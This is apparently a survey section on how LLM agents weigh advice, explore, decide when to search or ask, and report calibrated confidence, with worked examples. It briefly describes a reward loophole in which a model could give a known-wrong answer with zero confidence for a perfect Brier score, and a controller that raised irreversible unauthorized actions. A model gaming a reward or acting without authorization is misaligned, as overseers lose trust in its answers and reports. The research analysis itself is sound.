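Agents usually aren't told how accurate an adviser is, so they have to go by labels. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions along with the unanimous answers of up to nine "friends", "experts" or "other LLMs". The answers were right half the time whatever the label. On reading questions, the models followed nine wrong experts 37% of the time and nine wrong LLMs 16% of the time. Without any advice, they got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong, so the other LLMs had little influence. On moral questions, they followed nine wrong experts 64% of the time and nine wrong LLMs 39% of the time. Friends had about as much influence as LLMs.

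In another test, a person and an LLM gave conflicting answers. When a model changed its original answer, it moved towards the person's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the person was an expert, depending on the question set, but only 28% to 40% of the time if the person was a friend.

Deferring to experts is reasonable when nothing suggests they are unreliable, and the models never saw how often the experts had been right. The experiment therefore measures how much the models trust a label, not whether they would learn that an expert is no better than chance.

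Labelling a source "human" can have a different effect from labelling it "expert". In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had ChatGPT-4 combine pairs of numerical forecasts. When both sources made similarly large errors, labelling one as human reduced its weight by only 1.5 points out of 100 compared with an unlabelled source, and did not significantly change ChatGPT-4's stated trust. The paper also concludes that the model penalised human errors more than an algorithm's, but its regression gives nearly equal penalties of 0.29 and 0.30 points per unit of error.

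### Advisers that make the same mistakes

Like repeated tests, advisers that tend to be wrong on the same questions provide less evidence than independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer.

In the patch example, suppose the reviewer is right 70% of the time overall, but makes many of the same mistakes as the agent and approves 60% of the wrong patches that the agent rates at 0.9. Approval should then raise the agent's belief from 0.9 to 0.92, and rejection should lower it to 0.86. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that its adviser had been trained on the same data, but their Bayesian benchmark assumed independent errors. Gemma should have updated even less if it accounted for shared errors, so the ratio of 2.58 may understate Gemma's overreaction.

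Some evidence suggests that models discount repetition. Kawada and Kellis found that a second message supporting an answer moved models less than the first, and that an exact repeat had much less effect than a different message. Ignoring a copy is correct, but the models also discounted messages with different wording, which would be a mistake if the sources were independent. Noticing identical text is also easier than inferring that two differently worded reviews came from models with the same blind spots.

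Bajaj and Tiganj's results leave the same question open. In Llama 3.3 70B, nine experts who gave the wrong answer shifted the log-odds by 8.0, and nine LLMs shifted them by 3.7. These shifts would be justified for independent advisers if each expert were right 71% of the time and each LLM 60%. The model may have treated the advisers as independent and only that accurate, or as more accurate but with overlapping opinions. Testing this would require telling the model how accurate the advisers are and how often they make the same mistake.

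### Trying an unfamiliar option

The earlier two-tool problem showed that trying a new tool can improve results on later tasks. Researchers call this exploring, as opposed to exploiting what the agent already knows. Suppose tool A succeeds on 60% of tasks, and the agent initially considers every success rate for tool B equally likely, so it estimates B's success rate at 50%.

A greedy agent always picks the tool with the higher estimate, so it never tries B. Another agent tries B once, keeps it if it succeeds and returns to A if it fails. One success would raise B's estimate to 0.67. Over n tasks, the expected numbers of successes are:

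always A: 0.6n

try B once: 0.5 + (n − 1) × (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.6)

Trying B is better when there are more than four tasks. Over 100 tasks, it gives about 63 successes instead of 60. Both agents start with the same probabilities, so the greedy agent does worse only because its decision rule ignores the value of what it could learn.

An early study, *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024), tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on simple bandit problems with many different prompts. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned in writing and was given a summary of each option's results. The need for a summary suggests that the models had trouble keeping track of results as well as deciding when to explore. If an agent miscounts successes, its probability estimates will be wrong, and a better decision rule would not correct them.

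Later studies found similar problems. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often settled early on a worse option when their prompts did not tell them to explore. *TextBandit* (2025) tested four small open models that answered without written reasoning. Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89% of the time, compared with 38% for the larger Qwen3-8B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25% for Phi-2. The models tended to stick with an early choice even when it was not the best. Greater size did not guarantee better exploration, though these results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

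One simple remedy is to raise the sampling temperature so that the model's choices vary more. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to improve exploration without training, includes this among its comparison methods. Random variation is a crude form of exploration because it does not favour the options the agent knows least about.

Training works better. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained to copy a confidence-bound rule, or trained by reinforcement learning, performed about as well as that rule and Thompson sampling. Performance was measured by regret, the expected shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. The models trained by reinforcement learning also performed better on new kinds of bandit problem. But some of those rewarded for imitating the confidence-bound rule beat it by becoming greedier, and could abandon an option after a few bad results.

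Average regret can hide this weakness. If B succeeds 80% of the time, its first try fails in one case out of five. An agent that then gives up on B loses an average of 0.2 successes on every later task, or about 20 over 100 tasks. In the other four cases, it may settle on B quickly and lose very little. To find out why an agent dropped B, a developer can ask it to estimate each tool's success rate just before it chooses. An estimate near zero for B after one failure would suggest that the agent updated too far. A reasonable estimate of about one third, with many tasks still to come, would suggest that it undervalued what it could learn from another try.

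## Experiments with controllers that weigh the value of another call

On their own, language models often misjudge when to search, ask or stop, so researchers have built controllers that compare these options explicitly. Most researchers describe their controllers as weighing the value of another call against its drawbacks, but the calculations differ. Some controllers apply Bayes' rule to explicit probabilities, some use a trained predictor of how each action will turn out, and some add up scores that the language model supplies.

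### Stopping on a posterior

The coding controller that Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues published in June 2026 directly implements the proposal for explicit beliefs. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (Guo, Jasin and Lin, 2026) develops a similar calculation for a simpler task. Its router must give each item one of two labels, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and can query several language models first. It starts with the prior probability of each label, each model's accuracy on each label, the fee for a query and the penalty for a mistake. After each answer it updates by Bayes' rule, then either stops or queries the model with the lowest expected total cost.

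Guo and colleagues proved that the best policy is for the router to stop querying when the probability of "safe" is below a lower cutoff or above an upper one. Suppose a mistake costs 10, a query costs 1, and the router can make one more query to a model that is right 80% of the time on both labels. If the probability of "safe" is 0.6, stopping has an expected cost of 4. Querying reduces the chance of a mistake to 0.2, for a total expected cost of 2 + 1 = 3, so the router should query. At 0.75, stopping costs 2.5 and querying still costs 3, so the router should stop. The cutoffs in this example are 0.3 and 0.7, where stopping and querying have the same expected cost.

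Because many items share the same servers, each query also delays other items. The full price of a query is

fee + hμ / (μ − Λ)²

where h is the cost of delaying one item for one unit of time, μ is the rate at which the server can answer queries, and Λ is the rate at which they arrive. At 80% of capacity, the second term is 25 times as large as on an idle server. A higher price moves the cutoffs towards each other, so the router stops sooner.

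In simulations with two types of item, the policy reduced total cost by 5.8% on average, and by up to 24%, compared with one that ignored waiting times. This reduction measures the benefit of accounting for queues, not of Bayesian updating. The router is also given its sources' true accuracies, so the simulations do not test calibration. Like the coding controller, it treats its sources as independent given the correct answer.

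### Learning which judge to use

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) presents BayesianRouter, which chooses between reward models while a language model is being trained, not while an agent is working. Training requires a judgement about which of two responses is better, and the router can send each pair to one of four reward models, networks trained to make such judgements. For each reward model, it keeps a probability distribution over weights that predict how useful that model's judgement will be on a given pair. It chooses a reward model by Thompson sampling. The starting distributions come from 50,402 pairs that people had labelled.

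The trained language model beat its starting version in 63.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval-2, a test of instruction following. Training with the best single reward model gave 61.9%, and training with LASER, an earlier router based on confidence bounds, gave 60.5%. LASER picks one reward model for a whole batch of prompts, so its lower score does not show that Thompson sampling is better than confidence bounds.

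Wu and Lu also replayed 2,939 pairs for which the right judgement was known. The reward models that the router chose were right on 88.2% of them. This fell to 87.9% without updating during the run, and to 85.7% without the human-labelled starting data. Updating therefore added about 9 correct judgements, and the starting data about 75. The best single reward model, used on every pair, would have been right on 87.7%.

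The gain may be small partly because the router learns from an indirect signal. Its reward for choosing a judge is high when the resulting label gives a low training loss, which happens when the language model already agrees with the label. Wu and Lu measured the accuracy of the choices but not the calibration of the posterior.

### Choosing a question for the user

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE-Agent, which decides what to ask when a request leaves out details that a tool needs. The agent represents its uncertainty about the values to put into the tool call and scores each question by its expected value of perfect information, which is how much the agent would expect to gain from knowing the answer for certain. It also penalizes redundant questions.

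For example, suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to Alex, and the address book lists two people called Alex. The agent gives one a probability of 0.7. Reaching the right person is worth 10 and reaching the wrong one −20, so emailing the likelier Alex now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Knowing the right recipient would raise this to 10, so asking which Alex the user meant is worth up to 9. The agent also thinks the user is equally likely to want a PDF or a Word file, but the wrong format would reduce the value by only 1, so asking about the format is worth 0.5.

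An agent that always asked the question that removed the most uncertainty would ask about the format, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, rather than the recipient, which has 0.88 bits. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses this kind of measure, called information gain, to reduce ambiguity in requests.

SAGE-Agent increased coverage of ambiguous tasks by 7% to 39% and asked 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions than strong prompting and uncertainty-based methods. A prompted agent has neither an explicit list of possible values nor a calculation of each question's value, so we can't tell from a gain over prompting which of them helped.

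*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Dong and colleagues, 2026) also uses this approach. Its algorithm generates a few questions, samples plausible replies to each, and calculates how the best action would change after each reply. The algorithm accepts any method of updating beliefs, so it is Bayesian only if that method follows Bayes' rule. It looks only one question ahead.

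### Giving the model the probabilities

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, let the language model decide but put estimated probabilities in its prompt. They first tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could use such probabilities. In the test, one of three boxes contained a prize worth 1. The model could guess a box or check one, and each check multiplied the final reward by a discount factor γ.

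The model followed the reference strategy in 94% of games when it had the probabilities and reasoned in writing, but in only 23% without the probabilities and 20% without the reasoning. In one game, the three boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. Guessing the second box immediately had an expected value of 0.68. Without written reasoning, the model checked the first box, then the second, and then guessed the third. After two checks, the prize was worth only 0.04.

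Ding and colleagues describe a strategy of guessing if some box has a probability above γ and otherwise checking the most likely box. This isn't always optimal. With three equally likely boxes and a γ of 0.4, the strategy checks first, which is worth 0.27, while guessing immediately is worth 0.33. The 94% therefore shows that the model could apply a rule that accounts for the penalty for checking, but not that it always found the best action.

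A more realistic test used 1,000 questions about obscure facts. A correct answer earned 1 without a search and γ with one, where γ varied between 0.1 and 0.65. The agent should search if

γ × P(correct after searching) > P(correct without searching)

Ding and colleagues estimated the probability on the right by asking the model for its confidence and recalibrating that value with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to past outcomes. Recalibration cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.618 to 0.029.

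| Policy | Searches | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 61% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, given the probabilities | 65% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

By these averages, a rule that ignored the question and searched whenever γ was above 0.39 would have scored about 0.26. The model already scored higher than that using its own judgement, and the calibrated probabilities added only 0.01, which could be chance. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative, in which software applies the inequality to the same probabilities.

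In a third task, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one property of the format or run its code to see whether it worked, and each step reduced the reward. A small network estimated the format from clues in the filename. Its estimates were right 67% of the time, which was about the highest accuracy possible because the formats were partly random.

Ding and colleagues compared two agents trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, one with these estimates in its prompt and one without. The agent with estimates earned an average reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the agent without. The agent without estimates always tested the format before running code, whatever the costs, while the other adjusted to them. The reward with estimates fell to 0.251 when they gave every format equal probability and to 0.203 when they were confidently wrong,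 both lower than the reward without estimates.

### Outcomes of actions not taken

*ToolGate* uses an indirect signal to learn which tool calls are worthwhile, because the record of a run shows only what happened after the option the agent chose. Its agents answer questions about images, using tools for tasks such as reading text or detecting objects. For training, the researchers asked the agent for its best answer just before and just after each tool call. Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% changed a wrong answer to a right one and 9.9% did the reverse.

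The controller is a logistic regression that takes as input the text of the run, the proposed call and a few features such as the step number. It skips any call it scores below 0.5. In training, a call counted as worthwhile only if it turned a wrong answer into a right one and the agent's final answer was also right. Calls whose benefit came several steps later therefore counted as useless.

The controller's score is not a calibrated probability. In one training set, only 5.5% of calls counted as worthwhile, but training gave the worthwhile calls and the rest equal total weight. Even if the model fitted perfectly, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a probability of about 5.5%. The scores ranked calls only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.67.

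They still saved a lot of computation. With Qwen3-VL-30B, a controller trained on other datasets reduced calls from 2.73 to 1.00 per question and tokens by 36%, and accuracy went from 70.8% to 71.2%. Training on the same kinds of question as the test raised accuracy to 72.5%. With a larger model, calls fell from 1.34 to 0.20 and accuracy stayed at about 75%. Many calls evidently had little effect on the final answer, so even a weak signal was enough to find many that could be skipped.

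Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, directly observed the outcomes of actions an agent did not take. They worked in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents use tools and talk to a user. At 1,036 decision points, they copied the environment and tried every permitted type of action: asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The original agent then continued from each copy, which gave 3,115 outcomes.

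Their controller, SURE-Act, is a small language model that reads the last twelve turns and predicts three numbers for each action. It then picks the action with the highest value of

predicted success − predicted cost − predicted critical error

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. Liu, Jiao and colleagues did not assume that the predictions of success and critical errors were calibrated. They trained the controller to rank the actions at each decision point as well as to predict their outcomes, which improved its choices by 0.031 on this utility scale.

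Liu, Jiao and colleagues used an example to show a basic limitation of ranking actions from one trial each. Suppose action X beats action Y by 0.9 in 11% of trials and loses to it by 0.1 in the other 89%. X is better by 0.01 on average, but a single trial would rank Y first 89% of the time. They proved that the ranking part of their training would favour Y even with unlimited examples, because it depends on which action wins more often. By the same reasoning, it could favour an action that usually saves a little time but occasionally causes a serious error. Averaging repeated trials would help, but this example would need about 3,900 trials of each action for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

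The real labels were also very noisy. When Liu, Jiao and colleagues repeated the trials three times, changing only the random seed, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

SURE-Act lowered the agent's score by 0.071 when it could intervene throughout a task. It raised the score when a rule returned control to the agent for good after the controller had proposed the same type of action three times in a row. The gain was 0.034 on the original pool of tasks and 0.022 to 0.058 on new types of task, depending on the agent's model. For two of the three models tested on new types of task, the confidence interval for the gain includes zero when it accounts for variation between task types. Critical errors became more common in every version for which Liu, Jiao and colleagues report them.

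Another test suggests that the controller had not learned the value of information. It used 24 pairs of tasks, each with a missing fact that was available from the environment in one version and known only to the user in the other. In both versions of every pair, the controller preferred looking the fact up to asking the user.

SURE-Act scored about 0.45, while rules adapted from SAGE-Agent and Calibrate-Then-Act scored 0.30 and 0.31. The adapted rules were not the complete published systems, and they overrode the agent at every decision, mostly to ask questions. SURE-Act also did harm when it intervened too often, so much of the difference may come from how often each rule intervened.

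### Scores from the model itself

Collecting outcomes takes work, and a developer can avoid it by asking the language model to estimate the value of each action. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, built a controller that chooses between responding, searching, calling a tool, verifying and stopping. It picks the action with the highest score:

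gain − λ₁ × cost − λ₂ × uncertainty − λ₃ × redundancy

The model estimates the gain and the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer sets the weights. This formula resembles expected utility, except that it penalizes uncertainty separately instead of accounting for it in the probabilities of the outcomes.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the controller on 200 questions from HotpotQA. F1 measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. ReAct is a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls and decides when to stop.

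| Method | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.072 | 93 |
| Threshold controller | 0.126 | 350 |
| Search once, then answer | 0.163 | 451 |
| ReAct | 0.266 | 547 |
| Utility controller | 0.236 | 1,294 |

The utility controller beat the simple threshold but did worse than ReAct. It also used more than twice as many tokens as ReAct, even after a penalty on searches with similar meanings cut its use by 10.6%. The model's estimates of gain and uncertainty had correlations of only 0.15 and 0.01 with the final F1. Liu, Zhao and colleagues describe these estimates as heuristics, not calibrated probabilities.

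In a similar experiment in *ToolGate*, the agent reported whether each call would be worthwhile. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 60.0%, and the number of calls more than doubled. An instruction to use tools sparingly reduced calls only from 2.73 to 2.40 and barely changed the number of tokens.

### Simpler rules with similar information

A controller may beat an ordinary agent because it has more data, has been tuned, or uses a better decision rule. For each system, the table lists the reported comparison that comes closest to separating these explanations.

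| System | Source of its numbers | Calibration check | Simpler alternative | Advantage over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Exact posterior | Accuracies assumed known | Policy that ignores queues | 5.8% lower cost |
| Wu and Lu | Gaussian posterior | None reported | Same starting data, no updating | 0.3 points in accuracy |
| Ding and colleagues, files | Trained predictor | Accuracy only | Run code first, using the same predictor | 0.006 to 0.029 in reward |
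| Liu, Jiao and colleagues | Learned utility | Not assumed calibrated | One fixed action, used about as often | 0.014 to 0.020, uncertain |
| *ToolGate* | Learned score | AUROC only | Gate that sees only the tool's name | 0.3 points, with fewer tokens |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | Model's own scores | Weak correlation with success | ReAct | None |

Only Wu and Lu's comparison removes Bayesian updating while keeping the starting data. In the file-reading task, the agent trained by Ding and colleagues did significantly better than running code first only when the cost of running code was highest, and there it did no better than testing the format first. A developer could therefore have matched the agent, within the margin of error at each cost level, by testing the format first at the highest cost and running code first at the others.

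The *ToolGate* comparison suggests that much of the benefit came from correcting a general overuse of certain tools. A controller whose only input was the tool the agent had selected gained 1.3 points of accuracy over the unrestricted agent, compared with 1.7 for the full version. The full version saved more tokens, 33% compared with 25%.

A developer could isolate the benefit of Bayesian decisions by giving the same recalibrated estimates to two controllers. One would update them by Bayes' rule and calculate the value of each call, and the other would apply a threshold tuned on the same past tasks.

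Liu, Jiao and colleagues compared SURE-Act with several thresholds at recorded decision points. The best threshold, which used the model's stated confidence and took costs into account, beat the best fixed action by 0.002. SURE-Act beat the same fixed action by 0.009, while a perfect chooser would have gained 0.111. When the confidence threshold ignored costs, it did worse than the fixed action. The difference between SURE-Act and the best threshold was too uncertain to extend to other types of task, and on 89 new types SURE-Act's advantage over the fixed action disappeared.

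## Training models to update and to report confidence

Most of the controllers in the previous section corrected a language model's choices from outside. Researchers have also used further training to teach models themselves to revise their beliefs as evidence arrives and to state confidence that matches how often they are right. A model can learn either skill without the other.

### Imitating a Bayesian assistant

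In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate a program that updates by Bayes' rule. The task was to recommend flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the assistant saw three flights, each with a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommended one, then learned which one the user preferred. The user never stated the preferences behind these choices.

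The program, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts with equal probabilities for 624 possible sets of preferences. The simulated users always choose the flight that suits them best, so each choice rules out every set of preferences under which another flight would have been better. For example, a user who picks a short, direct, expensive flight over a long, cheap one with two stops can't care only about low prices, but the choice doesn't show whether they care about the duration or the stops.

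Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant recommended flights. For comparison, they trained other copies on conversations in which the assistant always gave the correct answer, the flight the user then chose. The table shows how often each model picked the user's preferred flight from new sets of three, after one round and after five.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
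|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Random guessing would score 33%, and the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy rose from 58% to 81%. The Assistant was often wrong, especially in early rounds, but the models learned more from its guesses than from the correct answers.

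A likely reason is that correct answers contain noise that cannot be predicted from the conversation. Suppose the conversation so far implies that the user will choose flight A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2. The correct answer is A in half of such conversations and B or C in the rest, although nothing in the text distinguishes one group from the other. The Bayesian Assistant recommends A in all of them. With unlimited data, a model trained on correct answers could learn the three probabilities and also recommend A, but Qiu and colleagues used only ten conversations per simulated user.

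This training rewards good recommendations rather than accurate stated probabilities. Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then used software to calculate the best flight from the ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation, suggesting that even a trained model can benefit from leaving the final calculation to a controller.

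### Beliefs and choices inside the trained model

A model could copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without holding anything like its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of the original researchers, examined this in the Gemma models. The Bayes-trained model made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, whereas other researchers found order effects in untrained models.

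Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained probes to read the user's likely preferences from each model's activations. The beliefs they decoded from the Bayes-trained model were closer to the Bayesian Assistant's. To test whether the models used these beliefs, they averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the user clearly had a particular preference, such as low prices. They mixed this average into the activations of a new conversation and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. A model that ignored the inserted belief would score about 0.5. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the other model 0.52.

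They also fed the decoded beliefs into an exact expected-utility calculation:

| Model | Agreement of its own choices with the Bayesian Assistant | Agreement of choices calculated from its decoded beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-trained | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The exact calculation barely improved on the Bayes-trained model's own choices, so the model's remaining errors seem to come mainly from its beliefs. The other model had useful information that it did not use in its choices. This conclusion depends on the probes, which may miss part of what a model represents, so 0.86 is not a firm upper limit. Across individual conversations, more accurate decoded beliefs were also not associated with more Bayesian choices.

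The Bayes-trained model does not seem to keep a running posterior that it updates each round. When Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked parts of its attention so that information could pass only from one round to the next, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When the model could gather evidence from all the rounds at once but could not carry forward intermediate results, it fell only to 0.68. A developer who shortens an agent's history to save computation may therefore remove evidence that the model still needs.

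### Learning what to ask

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose questions as well, whereas the flight assistant received its evidence without having to ask. The model's teacher was a small Bayesian program that keeps an explicit belief and asks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer would reduce the program's uncertainty.

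The model learned three tasks. In the first, it had to work out three hidden logic circuits by testing 18 of their 24 possible outputs. In the second, it had to recommend an unseen film after asking a user to compare ten pairs of films. In the third, it had to find a secret word among 40, using feedback on the letters of each guess. One version of the model learned to reproduce only the teacher's questions and final answers. Another also learned to write out the teacher's belief before each action.

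| Result | Before training | Actions only | Beliefs and actions | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All circuits correct | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average guesses to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing out the belief hardly mattered for the circuits, because each test directly revealed part of the answer. For films, the model had to infer how much the user valued eight attributes and then score 40 films. The actions-only model asked fairly informative questions but could not do this calculation. Giving it the teacher's questions barely helped, but applying an exact calculation to the answers it had collected recovered much of the teacher's success. The version that wrote out its belief listed its estimate of the user's tastes and a score for each film, so it only had to pick the film with the highest score.

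Written beliefs also let a developer see where an agent went wrong, but they can preserve a mistake. In about 2% of the word games, the model mistakenly dropped the secret word from its list of candidates and then repeated the same guess until the game ended.

When the student was trained only on actions, replacing the circuit teacher's approximate updating with exact updating reduced the student's success rate from 92.0% to 64.3%. Li, Chang and Garcia suspect that the exact teacher's choices among equally informative questions were harder to predict. They trained each version only once, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

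The teacher's rule also ignores payoffs. The circuit and film tasks had a fixed number of questions, so the students in those tasks never had to learn whether another question was worth asking.

### What developers want and what rewards encourage

Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that the model should be calibrated and open about its own confidence. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, presents the current version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. One of its five core values is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. In the previous year's version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that expressing uncertainty can reduce the harm from a model's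 mistakes.

OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and said it was exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026).

The usual reward for training models to reason does not encourage them to report uncertainty honestly. It gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while answering "I don't know" earns 0. The reward also does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so there is no penalty for claiming to be certain.

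The Brier score does encourage honesty because it is a proper scoring rule, one that gives a model its best expected score for stating the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states c, the expected loss simplifies to:

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's stated confidence affects only the (c − p)² term, which is zero when c = p. For an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.24, and stating 0.9 gives 0.33. The square is essential because, if the loss were the plain distance between c and the outcome, stating 0.6 would give an expected loss of 0.48 and stating 1 would give only 0.40, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

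The Brier score has a loophole if it is the only reward. A model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state zero confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole by subtracting the Brier loss from the reward for correctness. The expected reward is then:

p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)²

The best confidence is still c = p, and the expected reward is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other proper scoring rules don't preserve this incentive. With log-loss in place of the Brier loss, an answer with a 0.5 chance of being right, reported with 0.5 confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

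The combined reward does not train a model to decline. A guess with a 10% chance of success, reported with 0.1 confidence, receives 0.01 on average, slightly more than the 0 for saying "I don't know" with zero confidence. But because the model now reports that low confidence, a controller can reject the guess.

### Training with a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions. They sometimes removed the relevant paragraphs so that the model could not always find the answer. The model stated its confidence after each answer.

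| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The model trained only for correctness had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, equal to its error rate, and its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. We would expect both results from a model that always reports complete certainty. Training with the combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

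Some of this gain comes from learning the average success rate. A constant forecast of 62.1% would have a perfect ECE and a Brier score of 0.24. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, so it distinguished between questions, but only moderately well. The missing paragraphs may also have made doubtful questions easier to recognise than they would be in ordinary use.

Changing the reward improved calibration much more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained with the correctness reward to do this analysis before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence that a model expresses while it reasons.

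### Confidence in a whole attempt

An agent may be many steps from its answer, so Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded an agent for accurately predicting the final outcome. At every step, the agent stated the probability that its current attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, the training program scored each probability against the result with the Brier score.

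The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each household task in ALFWorld six times, and the training program compared the attempts. If all six failed, the success reward was the same for each, but the confidence reward was still higher for steps with lower stated confidence. The agent could therefore learn which tasks were hard. Hathidara trained four versions with slightly different calibration rewards, each with an added term to control the spread of stated confidences.

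| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUROC over all tasks, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| AUROC within each task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

The Brier scores are less impressive than they look. Failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. A model that stated a 5.7% chance of success at every step would get a Brier score of 0.054, about the same as the weakest trained version.

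Hathidara warns that an AUROC pooled across all tasks and steps can also be misleading. Suppose an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts at an easy task and 1 of 10 at a hard one. It states a confidence of 0.9 throughout each easy attempt and 0.1 throughout each hard one. If we take one step from each attempt, the pooled AUROC is 0.90, but within each task it is 0.5, because the agent states the same confidence whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

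Pooling steps can have the same effect. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 10 steps and another fails after 50, and the agent lowers its confidence by the same amount at every step whatever happens. The pooled AUROC is again 0.90 because most of the failed attempt's steps come after the successful attempt has ended, when the agent's confidence is lower, even though the agent states the same confidence in both attempts at any step they share.

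Both problems affected the results. In tests on recorded runs, training raised the pooled AUROC to 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in the text game TextWorld and 0.85 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two variables, the trained confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so it contained some information beyond them, most clearly in WebShop.

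Looking only at early steps mostly removes the effect of step number. At those steps in live ALFWorld runs, the AUROC over all tasks still improved, but the AUROC within each task did not change reliably. The agent had learned to recognise hard tasks sooner, including at its first step, before seeing the result of any action. A controller could use this to hand a hard task to a stronger model at the start, but not to decide whether to abandon an attempt and retry the task.

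Results were more encouraging in TextWorld, where the AUROC within each task rose after live training by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over whole attempts.

### New tasks, new tools and larger models

Bayesian teaching carried over to other recommendation tasks. Qiu and colleagues tested the flight-trained models on hotels, described by price and three new features, and on real products with written descriptions. The table shows final-round accuracy for the models before training, after training on correct answers, and after training on the Bayesian Assistant, in that order.

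| Model | Hotels | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 53%, 66% | 54%, 61%, 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41%, 56%, 65% | 59%, 63%, 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36%, 48%, 59% | 43%, 66%, 69% |

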